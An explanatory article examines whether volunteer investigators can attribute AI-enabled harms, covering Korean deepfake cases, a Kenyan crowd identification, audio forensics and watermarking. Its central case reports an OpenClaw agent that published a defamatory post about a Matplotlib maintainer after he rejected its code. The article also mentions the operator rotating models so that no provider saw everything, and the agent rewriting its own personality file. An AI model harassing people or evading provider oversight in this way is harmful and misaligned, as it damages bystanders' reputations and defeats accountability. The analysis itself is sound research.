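# Can volunteer investigators reliably attribute AI-enabled harms when official channels stall?

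## Who volunteer investigators are, and how official channels stall

A volunteer investigator looks into a harm without pay, official duty or legal powers, alone or in a group. Internet users were hunting for fraudsters and animal abusers this way long before generative artificial intelligence (AI) existed. Now that cheap software can fake a photograph or clone a voice, some of them investigate harms that AI helped to produce, usually after the police, a regulator or an online platform has failed to act. Victims, who may have no other help, and the people these volunteers name both have a stake in whether they can reliably work out who or what was responsible.

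In July 2023, a student showed a South Korean high school teacher Twitter screenshots of photographs that someone had taken of her body in the classroom, according to CNN, which published only her surname, Kim. Images with her face on naked bodies followed two days later. Police told her that they could identify the poster only by asking Twitter (now X) for the user's data. Kim and a colleague, also a victim of secret filming, feared that this would take too long and looked for the poster themselves. They concluded that the poster was a quiet student, who later faced charges.

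The case is encouraging, but CNN reported charges and no verdict. The first photographs were also taken inside Kim's own classroom, so the poster was probably one of a limited number of people who had been in it. A victim whose pictures came from a public social media profile would start with far more possible suspects.

### Investigators, crowds and newsrooms

Volunteers mostly do open-source investigation, often called OSINT (open-source intelligence), which uses material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, images, domain records and company registers. It needs no warrant, but it normally can't uncover private records such as the phone number behind an account or the IP address that identifies its internet connection. Some volunteers go further and enter closed chat rooms under a false identity.

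AI-enabled harm is harm that an AI system helped to cause, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Someone may misuse the system, for example to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person). The system may also fail, or an AI agent, a program that acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, may do damage that nobody ordered. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. In *Teenagers Arrested for Deepfake Sexual Abuse on Telegram* (2025), the OECD counted a Korean case as an AI incident because the offenders had used AI to make images that harmed people's rights.

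Victims such as Kim investigate only their own case. Unlike outsiders, they know who had access to them and who might bear a grudge, but they also badly want an answer, which can push them towards a wrong one.

Loose online crowds form around an event and dissolve after it, and nobody checks their output before it spreads. In the summer of 2024, local media and crowdsourced efforts uncovered large numbers of Korean chat rooms for sexual deepfakes on the messaging app Telegram, according to *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024). Lists of affected schools also circulated, but nobody had formally verified them when ABC News published *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*.

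Organised volunteer groups last longer than crowds and can set rules for how members check findings and who sees them. Paid newsrooms use many of the same techniques. The best known, Bellingcat, employs researchers and also draws on volunteers, so its successes cannot be credited to volunteers alone. In the Reuters Institute's *Anyone can be a digital detective now*, Thomas Mukhwana, an investigative journalist at the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, said he will not publish what he cannot confirm, whereas for people outside the profession "there's no process because they are the final say".

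Headlines tend to blur these groups. The "web sleuths" in The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026) are staff of the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, which the Korean government founded. They took down 318,000 images and videos for 10,600 people in 2025, and they collect evidence for prosecutions. Because they are staff, their results are not evidence of what volunteers can do.

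Investigating also differs from vigilantism, although some scholars use that word for any private investigation outside the law. Investigators make a claim about who did what, while vigilantes also punish the person, through acts such as posting a home address online, campaigning to have them dismissed, or using threats or violence. Publishing a name to an angry online audience can both identify and punish a suspect. In practice, the distinction often depends on whether the police or the public receive the name first.

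### How a case stalls

An official channel is a body with the power or duty to act on a report: the police, a prosecutor, a regulator, or the platform or AI company itself. It stalls when it refuses a report, closes it unsolved, waits for data it cannot get, or withholds what it knows. Volunteers can help with only some of these problems.

The first way official channels stall is by refusing a case. In November 2025 a civil servant at the Guro District Office in Seoul discovered that a senior official in her department was using AI-made pictures of the two of them as a couple for his profile on the messaging app KakaoTalk. She filed a complaint. Financial News' *Civil servant used AI to create 'couple photo' with female colleague* (2026) reports that within three weeks the police had found no suspicion of a sex crime, because the pictures showed no excessive exposure and no sexual act. The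 police did see possible defamation, and prosecutors returned that part for further investigation. A volunteer investigator would have had nothing to find, because everyone knew who had made the pictures. The official explained that making composites was his hobby. A volunteer might have supplied evidence if the police had refused for lack of it, but the obstacle here was the legal definition of the offence.

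Volunteers have most to offer in cases that the police close for lack of a suspect. A Korean university student whom CNN called Ruma received sexual deepfakes of herself from an anonymous Telegram user in 2021. She decided to act after learning that the police had ended investigations into other students' reports within months because they could not identify suspects. A volunteer can give one case more time than a police unit will. ABC News reported that, as late as autumn 2024, Korean law allowed police to investigate undercover online only when the victims were minors. A private person could still pose as a chat room member on behalf of adult women, as an activist did in the Seoul National University case, which ended in two prison sentences.

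Official investigations often lack data held by a platform abroad. X releases user information on a subpoena, court order or other valid legal document, which law enforcement must submit on its own letterhead, so a volunteer cannot request it. *サイバー空間における事後追跡上の障害に関する実態調査* (National Police Agency, 2025), a Japanese survey of obstacles to tracing suspects online, examined 635 unsolved cases from 2024 that involved the internet. It counted 687 obstacles, most commonly overseas links (208) and missing records (153). Speed also matters, as the missing records were connection logs in 74 instances, and in 16 of those the police had asked within a month of the offence. The cases were mostly hacking and fraud, and the survey did not single out AI, but a deepfake investigation needs the same logs. A volunteer cannot recover them. Volunteers can save public posts, usernames and links before someone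 deletes them, which gives the police something to ask about, and then reason from the content itself, as Kim presumably did.

Volunteers are in a worse position when the company responsible for the harm holds the only records, as an AI company does with its own model's logs. Outsiders can document what the system did in public, but they cannot determine from public material which user gave it which instruction unless the user or the company discloses it.

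Finally, an authority may know a name and withhold it, sometimes for good reason, such as an unfinished inquiry. Volunteers can often identify the person from public footage and social media, and the authority can later confirm or deny the result. But doing this in a hurry is dangerous. In Minneapolis in January 2026, a withheld name prompted a search that identified the wrong people.

### How many cases Korean police leave unsolved

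South Korea publishes detailed figures on deepfake sex crimes, but one pair has misled readers abroad. CNN, citing Seoul police, reported 964 cases from January to October 2024 and 23 arrests, a rate of about 2.4 percent. Gong, citing police statistics, gave an arrest rate of 48 percent for fake sexual material in 2023, when 180 cases were reported. The gap between these rates does not reflect a twentyfold decline in policing in one year.

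The two figures count different things. On 30 October 2024 the National Police Agency announced that it had caught 506 suspects that year and detained 23 of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Korean police statistics separate *geomgeo*, catching a suspect, from *guseok*, holding the suspect in custody. English reports use "arrest" and "detain" inconsistently for both, and ABC News wrote that police had detained all 506, when 23 were held in custody. The 48 percent is best read as a clearance rate, the share of cases in which the police caught someone, whether or not they then held that person. The 964 reports are a national total, although they were attributed to Seoul.

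Custody is rare for such offences in every period with available figures. Daum News' *Only 5.5% of online sex crime suspects detained* (2024) covers more than 7,000 people whom police investigated from 2021 to 2023. The Korea Herald gives figures for a crackdown from November 2024 to October 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* gives figures for the next crackdown.

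| Period | Offences | Suspects caught | Held in custody | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2024 | Deepfake sex crimes | 506 | 23 | 4.5% |
| November 2024–October 2025 | All online sex crimes | 3,557 | 221 | 6.2% |
| Six months from 17 November 2025 | All online sex crimes | 1,506 | 87 | 5.8% |

The suspects' ages probably explain much of this. Of the 506, 411 were teenagers, and 78 of those were too young for criminal punishment.

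Dividing the 506 suspects by the 964 reports does not give a success rate for 2024, because one case can have several suspects. More than half of the reports also came in after a crackdown began in late August, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024), so many investigations were only weeks old at the end of October.

The room for volunteers depends partly on how many cases the police leave unsolved. In 2023 they caught nobody in roughly half of the reported deepfake cases. During the crackdown that followed, they solved 3,411 of 4,413 reported online sex crimes, or 77 percent, leaving about a thousand unsolved. Deepfakes made up 1,553 of those reports. The Korea Herald reported that 895 deepfake suspects, or 61.8 percent, were teenagers, which implies about 1,450 suspects in all. The 77 percent is not strictly comparable with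 the 2023 rate because it covers other offences too, but the improvement is clear enough. The figures also leave out victims who never went to the police, and victims who have heard that Telegram cases go nowhere have little reason to report theirs.

### How the Telegram stall ended

For years, Telegram was the main reason such cases stalled. In June 2024 a police official said that the company did not cooperate with investigations and that officers relied on what they could recover from phones (The Asia Business Daily, *Rampant Sexual Exploitation and Drug Crimes on 'Telegram'... User Numbers Actually Increasing*). In August French authorities arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. On 23 September the company rewrote its privacy policy. The new terms let it disclose a user's IP address and phone number if it receives a valid judicial order confirming that the user is a suspect in a criminal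 case (Schneider, 2024, *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism*).

Accounts differ on when Korean police first obtained data from Telegram. Seoul police said in January 2025 that they had obtained crime-related data from Telegram for the first time, CNN reported, and they announced 14 arrests in a ring with more than 200 victims. But Choi (2025), in *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations*, cited the national police as saying that Telegram had answered over 95 percent of their requests since October 2024 and had provided more than 1,000 sets of user data by June 2025. Both accounts can be true if January marks the first arrest based on such data, as The Asia Business Daily's *Another Potential Crime Hub... 'This App' Gaining Attention as a Telegram Alternative* described it.

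An amendment in force since June 2025 has extended undercover investigation to cases with adult victims, and the police now use it much more often, according to Jang (2026) in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, a Korean report on the 1,506 suspects in the latest crackdown. This removes part of the advantage that volunteers had in chat rooms. Jang also reported that deepfake offences had fallen from the year before, which the police attributed to tougher law and enforcement.

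Another explanation is that some offenders have moved to apps where the police see less. *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (Korea Times, 2025) names Signal, SimpleX Chat and Viber as destinations. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports figures from an August 2026 forum showing that Korean police had received answers to about 15,466 of 26,697 data requests, or 58 percent, across all foreign messaging services and platforms. Korea had still not joined the Budapest Convention, the treaty under which states help one another with cybercrime investigations. Even a successful investigation can come late. In September 2026 police arrested a serving Seoul officer who, they said, had spent more than two years making over 400 explicit deepfakes of people he knew, according to *Police officer arrested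 over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026).

Volunteers had some part in ending the stall. The Korea Herald dates the police crackdown from the exposure of the chat rooms in August 2024. Crowds and reporters exposed the rooms and made them a national scandal, but the accounts don't show how much of the credit belongs to volunteers. Identifying thousands of individual users took phone forensics, undercover officers and account data, and Telegram changed its policy after an arrest in France.

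### Kenya: a crowd and a withheld name

In Kenya, volunteers went as far as naming a police officer. During protests in Nairobi on 17 June 2025, a camera caught the masked officer shooting an unarmed bystander at point-blank range. The police acknowledged an incident and promised justice but did not name the officer. AI played no part in the shooting, but victims of AI-enabled harm also face this kind of official stalling.

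Users of X, TikTok and Facebook searched the other footage from that day. According to the Reuters Institute, they found an unmasked officer who wore the same camouflage bandana as the shooter, along with a distinctive bracelet. Those items led them to a TikTok account whose owner had posted clips of himself wearing them. Within hours, people were sharing his name, mobile number and social media accounts. The next day the police named him and confirmed his arrest, and he later faced murder charges.

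This is about as good as a crowd identification gets. Several visual details pointed to one man, and his own police force confirmed his identity within a day. The Reuters Institute attributes the second police statement to public pressure. That seems likely, though the police could have identified him from their own deployment records and might have named him eventually. Mercy Mutindi, a Kenyan technology lawyer, argues that online investigators make police inaction hard to defend by handing over a nearly complete file. She also thinks many of them are more skilled than the officers who would otherwise do the work. Kenya's cybercrime unit serves the whole country from Nairobi with limited resources.

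The same search also produced bad evidence. Some users fed blurred photographs into AI image generators to sharpen the shooter's face. These tools add detail that the camera never recorded, and the resulting pictures spread alongside the authentic footage. Elsewhere in the protests, people published the photographs, family details and home locations of others who had done nothing wrong. One post showed a house where security agencies were supposedly holding detainees, and it spread widely before someone explained that the resident had no connection with the matter. Strangers phoned the broadcaster Fred Machoka at midnight to insult him over an accusation against his niece, a member of parliament. Kenyans who name the wrong person risk a defamation suit or charges under the country's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act.

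## What it means to attribute a harm

Attribution is a supported claim about what or who produced a harm. The crowd in Nairobi had only to identify a masked man in a video, not to work out whether a person had fired the shot. When an AI system may have played a part, identifying someone answers only one of several questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the next. Attribution therefore requires establishing several separate links between the cause and the harm.

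| Link | Question | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Did an AI system make the content or carry out the act? | Traces in the content or behaviour, or an admission |
| Model or tool | Which AI system was it? | Configuration files or the provider's logs |
| Account or site | Where online did the harm come from? | Public posts and domain records |
| Operator | Which person runs that account, site or agent? | Sign-up and connection records, payments, or a slip that gives the person away |
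| Direction | Did the operator order the act, or did the system do it unprompted? | The operator's instructions before the act |
| Causation | Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? | A comparison with what people could and would have done otherwise |
| Legal responsibility | Who has to answer for it in law? | A decision by a court or regulator |

Investigators can easily prove one link in an attribution and claim to have proved another. Showing that a fake nude came from a particular face-swapping app identifies the tool, but if the app has a hundred thousand users, this barely narrows the list of suspects. An account name doesn't establish who used the account either, because people share accounts, have them stolen and open them under false names. Kim, the Korean teacher, already knew the account but not who operated it.

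Whether a person directed the act is rarely in question with a deepfake, because somebody has to ask for one. The question matters a great deal with agents, since an agent can take a long series of steps after a single instruction. Direction also comes in degrees, as an operator may order an act, approve it, write a configuration that makes it likely, or not check what the agent does.

### How doubt accumulates

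Suppose a volunteer investigating a threatening post draws four conclusions: an AI agent wrote it, the agent used a particular account, a particular person runs that account, and that person ordered the threat. If the volunteer is 90% certain of the first, and 90% certain of each later one assuming the earlier ones are right, the probability that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The volunteer would be wrong about at least one of them in about one case out of three. To be 90% certain of all four together, they would need to be about 97% certain at each step.

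Each link's probability is conditional on the earlier links, which matters when links share evidence. Suppose two links are each 90% certain, both rest on the same screenshot, and either could be wrong only if the screenshot was forged. The chance that both hold is then 90%, not the 81% that multiplying would give. Volunteers also need to defend only the claims they make. Someone who reports only that an account posted an AI-written threat has two links to defend, that the account posted the threat and that AI wrote it.

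### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python programming library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, which also went by "MJ Rathbun", proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where Matplotlib's developers share and discuss code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib's maintainers want a human involved in new contributions and he had written up the task as practice for beginners. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

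Shambaugh, who told the story in a series of posts, is both the victim and the main investigator. He was unusually well placed to investigate because he had already tried AI coding agents on his own machine and had followed the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act continuously through whatever accounts its owner gives it.

Shambaugh had little trouble establishing that AI was involved. The account presented itself as an OpenClaw agent, and its posts read like machine-written text. He also noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the research and the back-to-back posts of about 1,000 words each came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. Tests for AI-made content have weaknesses, but here several clues supported the same conclusion. Connecting the account to the blog was even easier, because the agent itself had posted the link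 to its blog.

OpenClaw is only the framework in which a language model runs, and nothing public showed which model it was running. One reader guessed from the writing's emotional tone that it was a Chinese open model. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, non-profit catalogue of reported AI incidents, the entry *MJ Rathbun* lists OpenClaw as a developer, the deployer as unknown, and both the operator and the underlying model as not identified.

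Another reader ran the profile picture through a reverse image search and found Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Crabs and lobsters are a running joke among OpenClaw users, so the discovery explained the name but did not help identify the operator.

### What the activity record showed

Shambaugh asked his readers for plots of the account's activity by time of day. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract the activity data. Shambaugh followed Lehmann's instructions to collect a more complete set and put the files online for anyone to download.

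The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours in. One person does not sit at a keyboard for 59 hours, so something automatic was operating the account. Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. That inference is sound if "autonomously" means that the agent was running by itself.

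The chart doesn't show whether the owner ordered the attack. GitHub's public record lists what an account does but not what its owner tells it, so the chart would look the same if the owner had sent a one-line order in the eighth hour. Somebody could even have written the post by hand and uploaded it in the middle of the run. The record also contained nothing about who the owner was.

The time-of-day analysis might have helped with that if the account had gone quiet at certain hours, which could have hinted at when its owner slept, and so at a time zone. But much of the activity was replies to other people, so it would tend to peak when they were awake, and Shambaugh concluded that the plot mostly reflected when users in the United States were online.

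Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, developed a more formal version of the timing argument. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, and OpenClaw agents there wake on a schedule, at least four hours apart, to read and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while repeated prompting by its owner should make the intervals less even. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classed as human-influenced.

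Li had no set of agents whose status was known in advance, so the main check relied on a chance event, a 44-hour shutdown of the forum after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, which suggests that irregular agents tend to have attentive owners. It is weaker evidence that those owners prompted any given post. The premise is also in dispute. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a study by Eziz that did not reliably find the four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's posts.

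Even if the method works, it would not have settled the Rathbun case. Li left comments out of the calculation because agents react to other people at any hour, and the attack was a reaction to Shambaugh's rejection. Li acknowledges that the method can detect human influence but not the intent behind it.

### The operator comes forward

At this point nobody had claimed the agent, and an anonymous claim would have been easy to fake. Shambaugh asked any claimant to include a unique key in their message to him and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An impostor couldn't post the key from an account they don't control, while the real operator could do so without giving a name. Passing this test would show that the sender controls the account, but not who they are, whether anyone else has access, or whether the rest of their message is true.

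Someone came forward anonymously as the operator six days after the attack. Shambaugh does not mention a key in his account, but the operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which serves much the same purpose. The GitHub account also became inactive after he asked the operator to shut the agent down. A hijacker could in principle have done both, and one reader had noticed many attempts to plant instructions where the agent would read them, but a much simpler explanation is that the agent's owner did.

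The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to set up scheduled reminders to check GitHub for mentions, find projects, submit code and blog about its work. The operator said that they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing, and that their own messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

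The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, one clause of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduced it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", but the sentence is the only direct testimony on the point.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the plain text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right, but none to attack anyone. The default version of the file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech were added. The operator may have written the agent's combative character, or the agent may have developed it by editing the file.

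The agent had published its own copy of the file, which matched the operator's apart from some missing lines at the end. The match does not corroborate the operator's copy because the two sources were not independent: the operator controlled the blog where the agent wrote.

The operator's word is still the only evidence for the rotation of models, the wording of the file on the day of the attack and the absence of an order. The operator never revealed their identity. Shambaugh found a few clues to the person's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

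### Did someone order the post?

Readers doubted from the start that the agent had acted alone. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case the day after the attack, thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that it is trivial to make a bot do such things while staying in full control. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the attack's tone was too different from that of the agent's other posts, and suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally. Another commenter thought the owner had wanted to punish a maintainer for not appreciating the program.

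*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives this reading some support. Its researchers set up OpenClaw agents themselves and found that most seemingly autonomous actions still involved some human oversight, such as restarting a failed job or telling the agent to check its email. Restarting a job is very different from dictating an attack, but it means that a person was usually within reach. The Rathbun operator also described receiving reports from the agent and answering them.

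Shambaugh replies with a long list of evidence, including the speed of the research, factual errors typical of a language model, and a clear difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's, down to the shape of the apostrophes. Most of this suggests that a person didn't write the post, but it is weak evidence against the claim that a person ordered it, because a language model would write an ordered attack just as fast and in the same style.

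Some evidence bears on whether someone ordered the attack. The agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, which is strange for a troll's tool, and nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. Before the operator appeared, the agent also commented on GitHub that it was told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident. But the same comment implied that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying much on it. An operator startled by the reaction could also have produced the apology. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which would be a motive, though Shambaugh thinks outside opportunists were responsible.

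Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. That implies a 95% chance that an AI was involved and, if one was, a 75/95 or about 79% chance that the operator did not order or approve the attack. If anything, the 95% looks low. The 79% depends on how far one believes an anonymous person who, as Shambaugh notes, had a reason to play down their part. It is fair to think an unprompted attack is more likely than not, but a much stronger claim is hard to defend.

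Shambaugh cited Li's study as evidence for a human impostor. He said it estimated that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, though he noted that this might reflect people prompting real agents. Li's figure is the share of agents with irregular timing, so at most it indicates how often owners steer their agents.

Retellings of the case have tended to leave out the doubt. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that Shambaugh believed the operator's claim, but omitted the odds he gave. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states as fact that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. The summary that opens Shambaugh's own posts also states this as fact. The AI Incident Database, however, keeps "allegedly" in its title for the incident.

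Shambaugh has argued that it matters little whether someone ordered the attack, because a tool that will harass on command is as alarming as one that does so unprompted. A reader objected that it matters a great deal, since people who misuse AI can pass off their own acts as innocent machine errors. The reader is right about attribution, because an ordered attack is harassment by a person using a new tool, while an unprompted one is a failure of the system and of whoever left it unsupervised.

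The operator's messages to the agent in the hours before the attack would nearly settle the question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from a system's design, through the instructions and information it receives, to its errors in carrying out the task. Tracing that chain takes prompts, reasoning traces and exact model versions, which developers and deployers hold and public incident databases mostly lack. If the operator did rotate models, each provider holds only part of the record and may keep it only briefly. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

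### Cause and legal responsibility

To establish the causation link, investigators use what lawyers call the but-for test and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AIID also uses a form of this test. The test excludes cases in which AI was present but made no difference. If the Seoul official who made pictures of himself and a colleague as a couple could have made equally convincing ones with ordinary editing software, AI was not a but-for cause of the harm to her.

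The harm to Shambaugh was mainly to his reputation. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. If the agent acted unprompted, the AI clearly passes the test, since there is no sign that anyone else was planning to attack him. If a person wrote the post by hand, the AI fails it. If the operator ordered the post, the answer depends on whether they would otherwise have written 1,100 words about a stranger themselves.

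Suppose there is an even chance that a person who directed the AI would have caused the harm without it. Shambaugh's odds are 75% that the AI acted unprompted and 20% that someone directed it, so the probability that the AI made the difference is 75% plus half of 20%, or 85%. One can therefore be more certain that the AI caused the harm than that it acted unprompted, because the first claim can be true even if someone directed the AI.

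Passing the test does not make something blameworthy, since Shambaugh's rejection of the code, the release of OpenClaw and the existence of GitHub all pass it too. Legal responsibility requires a rule that picks out one or more of the causes, and those rules vary by country. In the United States, for example, a private person suing for defamation needs someone to sue and generally has to prove a false statement of fact and at least negligence by the defendant. The dispute over direction matters here because an order would be evidence of intent, but if the defendant never read the post, the claimant would have to argue carelessness.

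Nguyen and colleagues used the case to test a list of 20 questions meant to show where accountability for an AI system breaks down. They found a breakdown on 17, and no sign that anyone had sought a legal remedy. Their analysis concerns accountability in general and does not settle what a court would do. The parties who might answer for an OpenClaw agent include the program's developers, the companies that supply its models, the people who write its plug-ins, the platforms on which it acts and the operator. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, but a licence normally governs the developer and the people who use the software, and Shambaugh was a bystander. One of the experts the team interviewed, a computer science professor, compared an AI system to a dog that bites: "You are going to sue the person who owns the dog." Most legal systems would probably start with the operator, whom the volunteers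 could not identify.

Shambaugh had an easier harm to attribute that same week. The technology news site Ars Technica covered his story and quoted sentences he had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, so he guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open the page and had made the sentences up. He asked for a correction and an explanation. Within days the site admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and the reporter took responsibility and apologised. Shambaugh had less evidence than the 59-hour record provided, but the publication responded because it had named staff and a reputation to protect.

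## Establishing that AI was involved

Shambaugh could be nearly certain of AI involvement because the account that attacked him presented itself as an AI agent. People who fake photographs or voices usually hide it, so investigators have to work from the file, its history and other records of the event. They can mistake a fake for real or dismiss something real as fake, and either error can hurt people.

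### A cloned voice at Pikesville High School

In January 2024 a recording spread online that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of a high school near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had used AI to imitate him, according to the Baltimore news outlet The Banner. People shared the clip more than 27,000 times, and Eiswert received threats against himself and his family, Education Week (2024) reported. He went on leave while police guarded his house, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024).

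Before any arrest, two specialists told The Banner that the evidence of AI in the clip was overwhelming. The experts whom detectives consulted agreed that the clip was fake, but differed on how it was made. Catalin Grigoras, who directs a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content, later edits and added background noise, according to FOP Lodge 4's *‘Life will never be the same’*, a police union's repost of a Banner article. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Both findings can be right, but splicing alone doesn't require AI.

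Police also had evidence from outside the audio. CBS News reported that Darien had searched for OpenAI's tools on the school network and that police linked those searches to paid accounts. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, detectives subpoenaed Google for the IP address and recovery phone number behind the email account that had sent the clip, which led them to a relative of Darien and to Darien himself. A volunteer could have asked an audio expert for an opinion but could not have obtained Google's records.

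Police arrested Darien more than three months after the clip appeared. In 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour count of disrupting school operations, meaning he accepted that the evidence could convict him but did not admit guilt. Newsday reported a sentence of four months in jail. Because of the plea, no trial tested the forensic findings. *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* (Segelbaum, 2026), published in November 2026, covers his sentencing for a separate federal crime, the sexual exploitation of a child.

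### Real pictures called fake

The opposite error happened in Germany in September 2026. A photograph showed a motorway bridge hung with flags of the far-right party AfD, and within hours people were calling it an AI image or a montage from 2025. Video proved that the flags had been there (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Weidel-Foto von der A20*). Anyone who had published the supposed forger's name would have made a false accusation.

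A denial by the person shown or heard does little to establish whether AI was involved, because someone caught on a genuine recording may call it fake, just as a victim of voice cloning would.

### Finding the earliest copy

When someone has altered a real picture, the best evidence is usually the original, which may still be online. Comparing the two shows what changed. *Fact Check* (Malashenko, 2026), an article on the fact-checking site Lead Stories, mentions a picture of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Someone had made it by swapping faces in a photograph of Epstein with Donald Trump.

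A fully AI-generated picture has no original photo to find, but the person who first posted it may have been open about using AI. In early 2026, images spread of a young Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, and his mother with Epstein. According to *Dispatch*, EBU Spotlight's newsletter on digital investigation, journalists traced the letters "DFF" on the images to a self-described parody account on X that shares AI memes. Google's detection tool then confirmed that Google's AI had made them.

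The usual way to look for earlier copies of a picture is a reverse image search, which uses the picture itself as the query. A match from before the supposed event proves that the caption is wrong. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, and its weight depends on who is in the picture. A search in December 2025 for a picture of Melania Trump kissing Epstein found only two copies, both on X and four days old, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025). A genuine photograph of two such famous people would probably have surfaced years before. A private person's photograph may never have been online, so a victim of a sexual deepfake can't draw the same conclusion from a search that finds no earlier copy.

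Volunteers who skipped this search misjudged a picture that supposedly showed the evacuation of the US embassy in Kyiv in 2026. The entrepreneur Kim Dotcom posted it on X, and users attached a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate themselves. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, the note cited a reply from Grok, X's AI chatbot, and wrongly described the picture as old. AI had made the picture. The volunteers were right that the post was misleading, since MEAWW's *Did US pull staff from Kyiv after Russia threats triggered evacuation rumors?* reports that officials in Kyiv confirmed no foreign embassy had ordered an evacuation. An old photograph should have an older copy somewhere, but the note's writers had apparently relied on Grok instead of finding one.

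Grok has wrongly linked new, real photographs to older events. In 2025 it linked new pictures of troops in Los Angeles to the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. PolitiFact searched for earlier copies and found none from before 9 June, when the pictures appeared. That summer Grok also dated a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza to 2014 and identified her as a Yazidi refugee in Iraq. Social media users repeated the claim, according to AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. A date and place from a chatbot are at best a lead, and an investigator still has to find the older picture.

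### Watermarks and signed records

Some AI companies mark what their systems produce. The most widely used invisible mark in these cases is Google's SynthID. For images, Google trains two neural networks together. One changes pixels across the whole picture by amounts too small to see, and the other learns to recognise the resulting pattern even after cropping, resizing or compression. For sound, the system hides a similar pattern in a visual representation of the audio, then converts that representation back into audio. The pattern is part of the content, so a screenshot normally preserves it.

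A text watermark lies in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking one of several plausible next words, and a secret key can tilt those picks. If the key favours a random half of the candidates at each step, unmarked text will use favoured words about half the time, so a 400-word passage should contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. If the tilt raises the rate to 60%, the marked passage will contain about 240, which is four standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance about once in 30,000 passages. In a 25-word message, the same tilt gives 15 favoured words instead of 12.5, which often happens by chance. Google's method is more elaborate, but it also needs a fairly long text that nobody has heavily rewritten, so a one-line threat will usually be too short.

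With signed content credentials, a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record of how it made or changed a file, following a standard called C2PA. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. The signature does not show that the scene is real, because a camera that signs its files can photograph a fake on a screen. The record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot loses it, and many platforms have stripped it from uploads.

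The absence of a mark or record doesn't establish whether a picture is real. Its maker may have used a generator that adds none, such as an open model running on a home computer, or may have damaged the mark by editing the picture. Most genuine photographs have no credentials either. A missing SynthID mark makes it less likely that Google's AI produced a picture, but the picture could still have come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID.

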